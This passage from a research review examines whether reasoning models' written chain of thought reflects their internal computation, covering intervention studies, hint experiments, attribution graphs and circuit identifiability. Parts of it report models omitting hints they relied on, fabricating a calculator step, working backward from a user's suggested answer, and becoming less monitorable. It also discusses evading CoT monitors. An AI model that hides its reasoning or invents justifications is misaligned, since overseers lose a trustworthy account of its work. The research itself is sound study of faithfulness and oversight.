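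The researchers could also influence whether a model used a step. They found a direction in the model's hidden states that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps. Moving a step's states along this direction could make the model follow a self-check it would otherwise have ignored. A model can therefore use or ignore the same text, depending on the hidden states.

Models often recover when their reasoning goes wrong and they have room to continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions by nine open reasoning models and edited them at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own edited reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted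 it as robust if at least five of the answers were right.

Most models had near-perfect scores, although early edits did more damage and smaller models recovered less often. But a correct answer doesn't show that the edit had no effect. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long, and the models often recovered after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Even paraphrasing the earlier reasoning removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy. In our puzzle, a model that reads the altered 80, recalculates 2 × 51 − 21 and then answers 164 has used the text, even though its answer hasn't changed.

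The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so some answers may have been easy to find without the written steps. The final score doesn't show whether a model had the answer before it noticed the mistake, so the researchers can't tell from the score whether the model corrected the mistake or never relied on the written steps.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions something that influenced its answer. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably had an effect, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. According to Brauer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often left out hints they had relied on. In many of the settings tested, the models mentioned the hint less than 20%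 of the time, but they did so much more often in others.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint in its written reasoning seems to depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a harmful hint contradicts the model's own working, so the model has to address the conflict, while a helpful hint agrees with the working and can go unmentioned.

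Reasoning models mention such cues more often than ordinary models do, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) warns that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. The study tested for one influential cue at a time and used another model to judge whether the text mentioned it.

When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the reasoning is incomplete, but the model may still have carried out the steps it wrote. For example, a hint might determine whether the model adds or subtracts 21, and the model might then do exactly the arithmetic it writes down. Hint experiments therefore provide good evidence that models leave out causes of their answers, but weaker evidence that they invent steps.

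Accuracy can't replace any of these tests, because a high score on a reasoning benchmark doesn't guarantee that the written solutions show how the model reached its answers. *RFEval* (2026) inserted misleading reasoning and checked whether the answers followed it. A model that follows such reasoning faithfully will tend to be wrong. *RFEval* found no clear relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain.

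### Retrieval, or reliance on the text?

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, has proposed an explanation for why meaningless text can help a model. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the text a model writes changes its context, making it more likely to predict a suitable answer from patterns in its training data. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter. He also argues that, given how these models learn, describing the steps of a solution in advance would be much harder than guessing the solution.

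The approximate retrieval hypothesis fits the filler and maze results, and the finding that many written steps have little effect on the answer. But it can fit almost any pattern of success, because we can stretch "approximate" to cover whatever new problems a model solves. It would be easier to test if it specified how different a problem can be from the training data before retrieval should fail.

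The opposing argument is that hard problems force models to rely on what they write. If a problem requires more dependent steps than a model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, in ordinary words or in some code. Brauer and colleagues cite a related argument about oversight from Emmons and colleagues: when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get substantial help.

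The maze experiments don't refute this. A network could solve most of those mazes after writing about a different maze, so solving them evidently didn't require meaningful text. The finding that 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect doesn't refute it either, because a model could rely heavily on the rest. But even if a hard problem requires some text to carry results, much of the surrounding text may still be padding or rationalisation.

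We could compare the two views by making small changes to intermediate values in the model's written reasoning on long problems unlike any in the training data. If the model mostly retrieves its answers, it should rarely give the specific answers that the altered steps imply. If it relies on the intermediate results in the text, it should often give those answers, unless it notices the error. The same model might behave differently on easy and hard problems.

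Monitorability is how well a reader of the text can detect what a model is doing. It differs from faithfulness because a text might describe real steps but omit the one fact an overseer needs. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. This could mean that the model does more without writing it down, that it leaves more out, or both. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. For the model that solved a famous geometry problem in 2026, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the reasoning, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described it to Quanta Magazine as the chain of thought itself.

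### Written steps seen from inside

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working with attribution graphs for the relevant tokens. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The graph showed Haiku using the square root of 64, so it did carry out the step. In another, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed, although the graph's error nodes might hide some of the work.

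The last problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians, it is about 0.76) and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, it had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. All three solutions look equally sensible to a reader who doesn't check the numbers.

These cases can show whether a particular step happened as written, which tests on the final answer can't. But the researchers chose three examples and traced only a few tokens in each, so we don't know how often Haiku behaves in these ways. The graphs also don't establish that it followed a whole procedure, even in the case where it did compute the square root.

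Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, gave up this detail in order to compare whole chains of thought across models. They replaced the hidden states at the positions of the written reasoning with states from a run without it, one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer dropped. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere in the text. If C is the drop for the reasoning and R the drop for the random positions, their index is, apart from safeguards against very small numbers,

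CoT Mediation Index = max(0, C − R) / (C + R).

If C is 3 and R is 1, the index is 0.5. Averaged over layers, it was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, but only 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. In most models, only some layers had any effect. On school maths problems, the index tended to be higher when a question required more computation, as we would expect if harder problems make models rely more on the text.

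A low index doesn't prove that a model bypassed its reasoning. The researchers point out that attention may already have copied the relevant information to other positions before they intervene. Subtracting R from C can also produce an index of zero even when the reasoning matters a great deal, because R can be as large as C if the random positions include crucial parts of the question. A high index is ambiguous too, because the states at the reasoning positions contain the written words along with anything else the model computed there. The experiments with dots showed that this other computation can affect the answer even when the words are meaningless.

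Attribution graphs can also help find mistakes in written reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote, using transcoders in place of its MLPs. They trained a classifier to use properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step was correct.

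For arithmetic, the classifier rated a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method without graphs. On written maths problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. But a classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57% on the written problems, so it seems to learn signs of error that are specific to each task.

In one case, the researchers also corrected an error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model had correctly written 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. When the researchers switched off a feature associated with multiplication, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is causal evidence that the feature contributed to the wrong order of steps, but it doesn't show whether the model's correct steps describe the procedure it used. Haiku's square root would have counted as correct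 even if the model had guessed it, and a wrong step can accurately record a wrong computation.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithfulness directly. Their program builds one graph from the model's internal circuits and another from its representations of the written sentences, then measures how much the two differ. It classified 69% to 78% of solutions correctly across four sets of questions. However, people had labelled the solutions as faithful or unfaithful based on signs such as a justification made up after the fact. The detector was therefore trained to reproduce these judgements, and nobody had independently established what the model computed.

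Long reasoning can also change how a model represents the problem. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model solved 96% of the puzzles in the ordinary version, which uses actions such as "pick up". It solved about a third in a disguised version, which keeps the same rules but replaces the names with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". The model then has to work out what each word means.

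The researchers used 15 sets of names and tracked the hidden states for each action as the model wrote. States for the same action became more alike across the different names, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, while states for different actions moved apart. Inserting the later representations near the beginning of other solutions raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Averages over many sets of names worked better than representations from a single set, which suggests the model had formed something like a general notion of picking up a block.

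This is evidence of a change that builds up over thousands of forward passes and that the model doesn't describe in its text. But the effects were small on average, and some had other explanations. Even random changes in early layers improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words. Subtracting the later representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than a control. The model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when a single vector replaced the states for all the actions.

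QwQ's base model, which has no training in long reasoning, showed nearly the same changes when it processed QwQ's text. The ability to refine these representations therefore seems to exist before that training, and QwQ may have an advantage because it writes enough text to use that ability. It is still unknown how QwQ turns the refined representations into a plan. It could search through possible moves, work backwards from the goal or recall a similar puzzle, and Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test which.

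## Can several incompatible circuits explain the same behaviour?

Suppose two researchers find different circuits that each reproduce everything a model does on a task. If their criteria don't favour one circuit over the other, neither researcher can claim to have found the mechanism. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. For example, if we only ever observe a + b, and it is always 10, we can't determine whether a is 3 or 7 from more observations. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and criteria leave only one candidate.

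If the map from activations to a procedure can take any form, every procedure fits every network and identifiability fails. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether it also fails under the criteria researchers ordinarily use. They chose networks small enough to let them list the competing explanations one by one.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

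The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It might compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both hold. To show that it does, a researcher would have to identify which logical steps the network takes and which neurons take them.

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept each part that computed XOR correctly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logical operation that fitted each neuron's activations. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched all groups of neurons for those where swapping values had the effect the algorithm predicted, keeping the groups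 with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 different circuits get every answer right |
| What does a given circuit compute? | About 536 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms they tested reach an IIA of 1 |
| Where in the network is a given algorithm? | Several places for each, with 159 mappings in total |

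Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 explanations from circuits and their interpretations alone. They count two explanations as incompatible if the two describe different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the model. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense.

### How one neuron can have two readings

A second XOR network of the same shape shows where such numbers come from. It has 59 perfect circuits, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of them. The activation of its first neuron depends on how many inputs are true:

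| True inputs | Activation | Value if we cut at −0.003 | Value if we cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the two cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut and "neither" with the higher cut. Another neuron in the same layer also allows both readings. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one neuron for each. Half of the 24 readings assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other half do the reverse. The first neuron arguably does something simpler than either by counting the true inputs, but the researchers allowed only readings with two values.

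An interchange intervention would rule out at least one of these assignments. We run the network with both inputs false, but replace the first neuron's activation with its activation from a run with one true input. If the neuron stands for "not both", its value is still 1 and the output should stay false. If it stands for "neither", its value drops to 0 and the output should become true. The circuit-first strategy didn't include this test because it only required an interpretation to fit the activations in ordinary runs.

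Testing with interventions greatly reduces the number of competing explanations. The circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations of this second network. The algorithm-first search, which requires perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), tried 56 formulas for XOR and found that four fit, with a total of 12 mappings. The comparison is inexact because the two searches allowed different logical operations.

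Some of the remaining 12 also differ only in wording. One formula is "A or B, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". If we exchange the labels "true" and "false" at the hidden neurons, the first formula becomes the second. The other two formulas are related in the same way, which leaves two procedures in six mappings. One procedure combines "A or B" with "not both". The other does this and then redundantly checks "A or B" again. Even the simpler one has two possible locations, because either of two neurons can serve as "A or B".

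The network therefore has fewer distinct accounts than the headline numbers suggest, but still more than one. The researchers also scored swaps of one variable at a time, which is less demanding than testing a whole procedure with its variables in combination. They note that IIA falls short of full causal abstraction, which would require accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving out any component.

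### Do larger networks have more explanations?

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm-first mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had a single circuit with a single interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that contained more than 70% of the network.

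Training a network on several tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer neurons spare. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained on between one and six logical operations at once, the number fell significantly up to four operations and then levelled off. Training to a lower error ruled out some algorithms but left much of the ambiguity.

The enormous size of language models should increase the number of explanations, but the many tasks they learn should reduce it. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the entire network has at least 3,209.

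Circuits in language models may be less ambiguous, because they have to match the model's probabilities on hundreds of varied prompts, whereas a circuit for XOR only has to get four cases right, give or take some noise. But nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so a researcher who finds one that passes this test doesn't know how many others would.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

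Researchers can run a circuit search several times on a language model and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a copying task and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers made four versions of the task, each using words of a different frequency, and a fifth that mixed them, all with the same rule.

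They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection between components if doing so hardly changes the output. Three searches for each model and version gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words tended to be larger, and circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequencies. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least one circuit for each of the five versions. These differences could easily be misread as evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

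To test this, the researchers started from the connections that all five versions shared and added those found for only one version. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mostly on that version. In the largest model, they raised accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.76 on their own version and by 0.73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.01. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization" and report that interchange interventions between versions also support it.

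Repeating the search on words of the same frequency changed the circuit too. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit did almost exactly as well on data from another search as on the data used to find it.

Redundancy can explain why the same model yields different circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose two attention heads both supply the word to copy, and either one is enough. If an algorithm tests the first head first, removing it makes no difference, so the algorithm discards it. Removing the second head then ruins the answer, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm tests them in the other order, or if a slight difference in the prompts makes the second head look less important, it keeps the first head instead.

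In the largest model, however, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. Circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain most of the connections in the others, plus some more.

The team sees its findings as evidence that the problem in the toy networks also exists in real language models. This is true of where the computation happens, but the study doesn't show that two different copying algorithms fit the models equally well. The connections shared across the five versions centre on one known mechanism, in which some heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use this to find the earlier match and copy what followed. The study's task is also far simpler than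 the inferences that reasoning tests are meant to measure.

### How the method of measurement affects the result

A circuit's faithfulness is its score on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1. To calculate it, researchers replace the activations of components outside the circuit with zeros, their averages, or their values on a different prompt. The last option preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so the choice of the other prompt partly determines which behaviour the circuit explains.

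Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to choices such as what replaces the removed activations, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose own study contains an example. The connections they found for one word frequency kept a small advantage on that frequency when they replaced the removed activations with those from another prompt, but the advantage disappeared when they set the activations to zero.

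A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the circuit consists of components or connections. If a circuit includes only one of a head's 50 connections, many studies still leave all 50 intact during the test. This can make a circuit that does almost nothing by itself look nearly complete. In the copying study, it raised the accuracy of circuits by up to 0.85 on the same scale from 0 to 1, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

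Researchers also have to decide how faithful a circuit must be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small. One received ordinary further training, and the other was trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its word vectors. Both completed more than 99% of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with the right name. The number of connections needed to reach each level of faithfulness was:

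| Faithfulness | Ordinary version | Resistant version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary version seems to have the simpler circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many connections as the resistant version. The 16,000 connections are about half of all those in the model, so it is questionable whether to call them a circuit. All four resistant versions that met the study's criteria needed fewer connections at 90% and 95%, and the same was true in another pair trained on different text. The study covers only one small model and one task on which the versions performed equally well, and it tested only a few circuit sizes. Still, it shows that saying one model has a smaller circuit than another means little without giving the threshold. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below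 85% as a faithful circuit, but other researchers could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

### Backup components and dormant pathways

In the example of the two heads that supply the same word, both were active all along. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a related problem, which they called the Hydra effect. When they disabled important attention heads, other heads partly made up for the loss by contributing more. Because of this, we underestimate a head's role in the intact model if we judge it by how much the output changes when we remove it. One remedy is to remove the suspected backups first and then test the head again.

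Interventions can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a model use a route it normally doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's activations contain two directions. The first has the value 1 when a sum requires a carry and 0 when it doesn't, but it doesn't affect any later component. The second is 0 for every ordinary sum, but later components would add 20 times its value to the answer. For 27 + 64, which requires a carry, the first value is 1 and the second is 0.

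Now we search for a single direction that controls the carry, and we find the diagonal between the two directions. When we replace the diagonal's value with its value from a sum without a carry, the values along both directions fall by 0.5, to 0.5 and −0.5. The second direction then lowers the answer by 10, from 91 to 81. Switching off a carry would have the same effect, but the model doesn't use either direction when it adds.

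Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that interventions on subspaces can activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is vulnerable to this problem because it learns a direction by training it to produce the predicted answers. The false carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B arose in much the same way. Before trusting a direction, researchers should therefore check that its parts vary on ordinary prompts and that the model does worse without them.

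### Comparing methods on the same tasks

For years, each new method came with its own tasks and measure of success. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, with one part for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a particular variable.

The first part avoids having to choose one threshold. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two scores are

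CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. The first (the circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well. The second (the circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so 0 is best. The two can disagree because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, if it leaves out components that work against that answer. If f were 1.2 at nearly every size, CPR would be about 1.2, which looks excellent, but CMD would be about 0.2.

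The best method overall was a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. On arithmetic, the distance between its circuits and Llama-3.1 8B rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the distance was 0.22, so its circuits were less faithful on the questions closest to an ordinary reasoning test. Methods that selected whole components did worse than those that selected connections.

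In the second part, the researchers proposed a variable and used swaps to test whether a method could find it. For multiple-choice questions, they proposed that a model first represents the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. To tell these steps apart, they paired questions that differed in both letters and positions. Copying the position from the source question should make the model answer with the letter at that position in the base question, while copying the letter should make it answer with the source question's letter. DAS separated the two well. In Gemma-2 2B, its IIA at the best layer was 96% for the position and 100% for the letter. This supports a two-step account of how the model reports its choice. It doesn't show how the model works out which option is right, because the researchers took that step as given.

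The benchmark also included the carry in two-digit addition. In Gemma-2 2B, all methods performed at chance. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best IIA was 66%, which the researchers describe as only a faint sign of success. They suggest the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way these methods can't detect.

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the standard dimensions of the activations, and often did worse. For the position of the correct option in Gemma, the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 57% with these features and 76% with the standard dimensions. This counts somewhat against the view that such features are a model's natural units of computation. But the benchmark used publicly available autoencoders and variables that people had chosen in advance, and it didn't test the transcoders used in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

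Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. Their rankings help researchers choose a method, but they are based on faithfulness and IIA, the same criteria that several incompatible explanations of the XOR network satisfied. A high rank means that a method finds good candidate explanations, but it does not show whether others exist.

### Models whose procedure is known

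A more direct check is to build a procedure into a model and see whether a circuit-finding method recovers it. Gupta and colleagues (2024) created a set of such models, called InterpBench. Following their approach, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to choose the right name through a circuit they had specified. They measured how often each method ranked a connection from this circuit above one from outside it. The best method did so 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random ranking.

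A method that finds highly faithful circuits in one model can fail to recover the true circuit in another. Exact activation patching replaces the signal along one connection at a time and measures the effect. On the same task in GPT-2 small, it found the most faithful circuits of any method, with a distance of 0.02. In the model with the known circuit, it ranked the right connection higher only 28% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the researchers gave this slow method fewer examples. Testing each connection alone can also misjudge connections that matter in combination.

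One weakness of models with built-in procedures is that ordinary training may produce messier mechanisms than the ones researchers design. The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI described in 2025 are a compromise, because they learn their own procedures but have small circuits. Small circuits should leave fewer candidate explanations, but not necessarily only one, because even the tiny XOR networks had many. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

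### When do two circuits give the same explanation?

To recognise when competing explanations are really the same, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the XOR formulas that differ only in their labels would presumably count as one explanation. The formula with the redundant check would not be equivalent to the simpler one, because a network can compute XOR without that check.

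Nobody can examine every possible model, so they approximate the idea with a score they call congruity. They take two models and make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the procedure. They then ask whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models follow the same procedure, the variant should be closer only about half the time. Over n rounds, with one comparison for each model per round, let s be the number of times the variant is closer. The score is

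congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. Congruity is 0.9 if the variant is closer in 11 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

In a test on 600 networks with hard-coded procedures for checking a list of numbers, networks with the same procedure had high congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks that use different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. The score therefore also seems to reflect how closely two procedures are related.

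Sun and Toneva then studied the task of choosing the right name, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This result agrees with the earlier studies but isn't independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components they could change. If those circuits are wrong, the variants may not preserve the procedure. We also can't learn from the score what the shared procedure is.

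### Are prediction and control enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts what a model will do and lets us change that behaviour. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which refer to different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Wu and colleagues (2024) gave a similar answer to the warning about dormant pathways, arguing that the explanations DAS produces are still useful for prediction and manipulation.

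For some purposes, this is a good reply. Someone who wants to stop a model from making a particular mistake needs an intervention that works reliably on new prompts, and intervening on a dormant pathway might be enough. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while competing circuits usually agree only on the experiments already run. For example, both readings of the XOR neuron fitted every ordinary run, but a single swap would distinguish them.

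Competing explanations can predict the same behaviour but differ on whether the model carries out a particular reasoning step, which is often what a claim about reasoning is about. Suppose one explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers includes a carry and another doesn't. If both passed all our tests, we could use either to predict the model's answers to those sums, but we wouldn't know whether the model carries. We also wouldn't know what it would do with longer numbers, where the two procedures might give different answers.

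Showing that a model does not use a mechanism is even harder. Suppose a circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin reproduces a model's answers perfectly. This shows that the route through Texas is sufficient, but another circuit in the same model might reach Austin by a direct association. To claim that the model doesn't rely on this shortcut, we would have to look for the second circuit and show that disabling it makes no difference, even when possible backup circuits are disabled too.

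However, a claim about reasoning doesn't require a circuit that is unique in every connection. The circuits for copying rare and common words differed in many of their connections, but they shared the heads that find the earlier match and copy what followed. A researcher can defend the claim that the model copies this way without knowing which of the 75 circuits is right, as long as the claim includes only steps that all the surviving candidates share.

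## How can behavioural and internal evidence be joined in one test?

When several candidate circuits fit a model's behaviour equally well, a researcher needs new questions or interventions for which the circuits predict different results. A test battery can cover thousands of questions but reveals no mechanism, while a traced circuit reveals part of a mechanism, usually for a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one attribution graph, so reading the graphs for a battery of 200 questions would take about ten working weeks.

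### Why each kind of evidence needs the other

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should start from behaviour. They criticise work that looks inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions, but their main objection also applies to work on reasoning circuits. Researchers who look for beliefs typically list the marks of a belief, such as being mostly true and guiding behaviour, and then probe for an internal state that has them. But other states, such as acceptance, have the same marks. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To find out which of the two a model has, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what it does, because a probe trained on true and false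 sentences can't distinguish them.

Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. Some fish sense objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that broad signals came from other fish and narrow ones from prey. They then tested narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

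They also want behavioural tests to be severe in Mayo's (1996) sense, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. The sum 45 + 57, for example, is a severe test for the faulty carrying rule. Only internal evidence can provide a severe test against a rival procedure that always gives the same answers. But an intervention on one prompt doesn't severely test whether the mechanism works on other prompts.

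Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and they consider slow, piecemeal progress a virtue. The case for studying mechanisms starts from this limit on behavioural evidence. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough size with a last digit, we know which sums to try next, which we couldn't learn from a list of correct answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that understanding why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does, and that interpretability could become a richer form of evaluation if we trusted it. Much of that trust has to come from behavioural evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Behavioral Evidence*, part of an online framework for judging circuit claims, treats behaviour as the direct test of whether a circuit explains what it is supposed to.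 Its checks include whether a circuit found on one task also works on related tasks.

### Five steps

A joint test could go as follows:

1. Before looking inside the model, write down at least two procedures that would give the right answers, including the most plausible shortcut.
2. Find questions and interventions for which these procedures predict different answers.
3. Use one set of prompts to find states that may carry the intermediate values, then fix the site and the map.
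4. Repeat the interventions on new prompts, some of them in a different wording, and make the same interventions at random sites.
5. Use the circuit to predict which further questions the model will get wrong, then ask them.

The order matters because a researcher who has seen the results can nearly always find a procedure that fits them. Bugaud proposes a similar sequence in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data and checks it blind on models not used in the analysis. The researcher then runs interventions of varying strength, with controls, and finally a test on a different kind of data.

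### An example about height

Suppose we want to know whether a model can combine two comparisons. The figures in this example are invented. The model receives 200 prompts such as "Ann is taller than Beth. Beth is taller than Cara. Who is taller, Ann or Cara?" In half of them, "shorter" replaces "taller" in both statements, so the right answer is Cara.

One possible procedure puts everyone on a ladder. Ann starts on rung 0, Beth goes one rung lower, and Cara goes one rung below Beth, on −2. The procedure then compares Ann's rung with Cara's. A shortcut looks only at the first sentence that mentions the first person in the question. If that sentence makes her the taller one, it answers with her name, and otherwise with the other name. The shortcut never combines the two sentences, yet it is right on all 200 prompts. The two procedures disagree elsewhere:

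| Case | Ladder | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Three people in a chain, Ann or Cara? | Ann | Ann |
| Four people in a chain, Beth or Dora? | Beth | Dora |
| "Ann is taller than Beth. Dora is taller than Cara." Ann or Cara? | No answer follows | Ann |
| Three people, but we move Beth two rungs above Ann during the run | Cara | Ann |

A correct answer about four people would show that the model doesn't rely on this shortcut in that case. But it might still use the shortcut for three people, where it works, so we also need the intervention in the last row. We take the state that seems to hold Beth's rung in another run and copy it into the original run. If this moves Beth to rung 2, the second sentence puts Cara on rung 1, above Ann, and the ladder procedure gives the answer "Cara".

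The source run should let us tell a representation of the full height order from a shortcut. "Ann is shorter than Dora. Dora is shorter than Beth" would correctly put Beth two positions above Ann. But patching a site that only records Ann as the shorter one in her sentence would also change the answer, and we would mistake that shortcut for the full order. A better source is "Ann is taller than Dora. Eve is taller than Ann. Beth is taller than Eve." Beth is still two positions above Ann, but the first sentence makes Ann the taller one, so the shortcut predicts no change.

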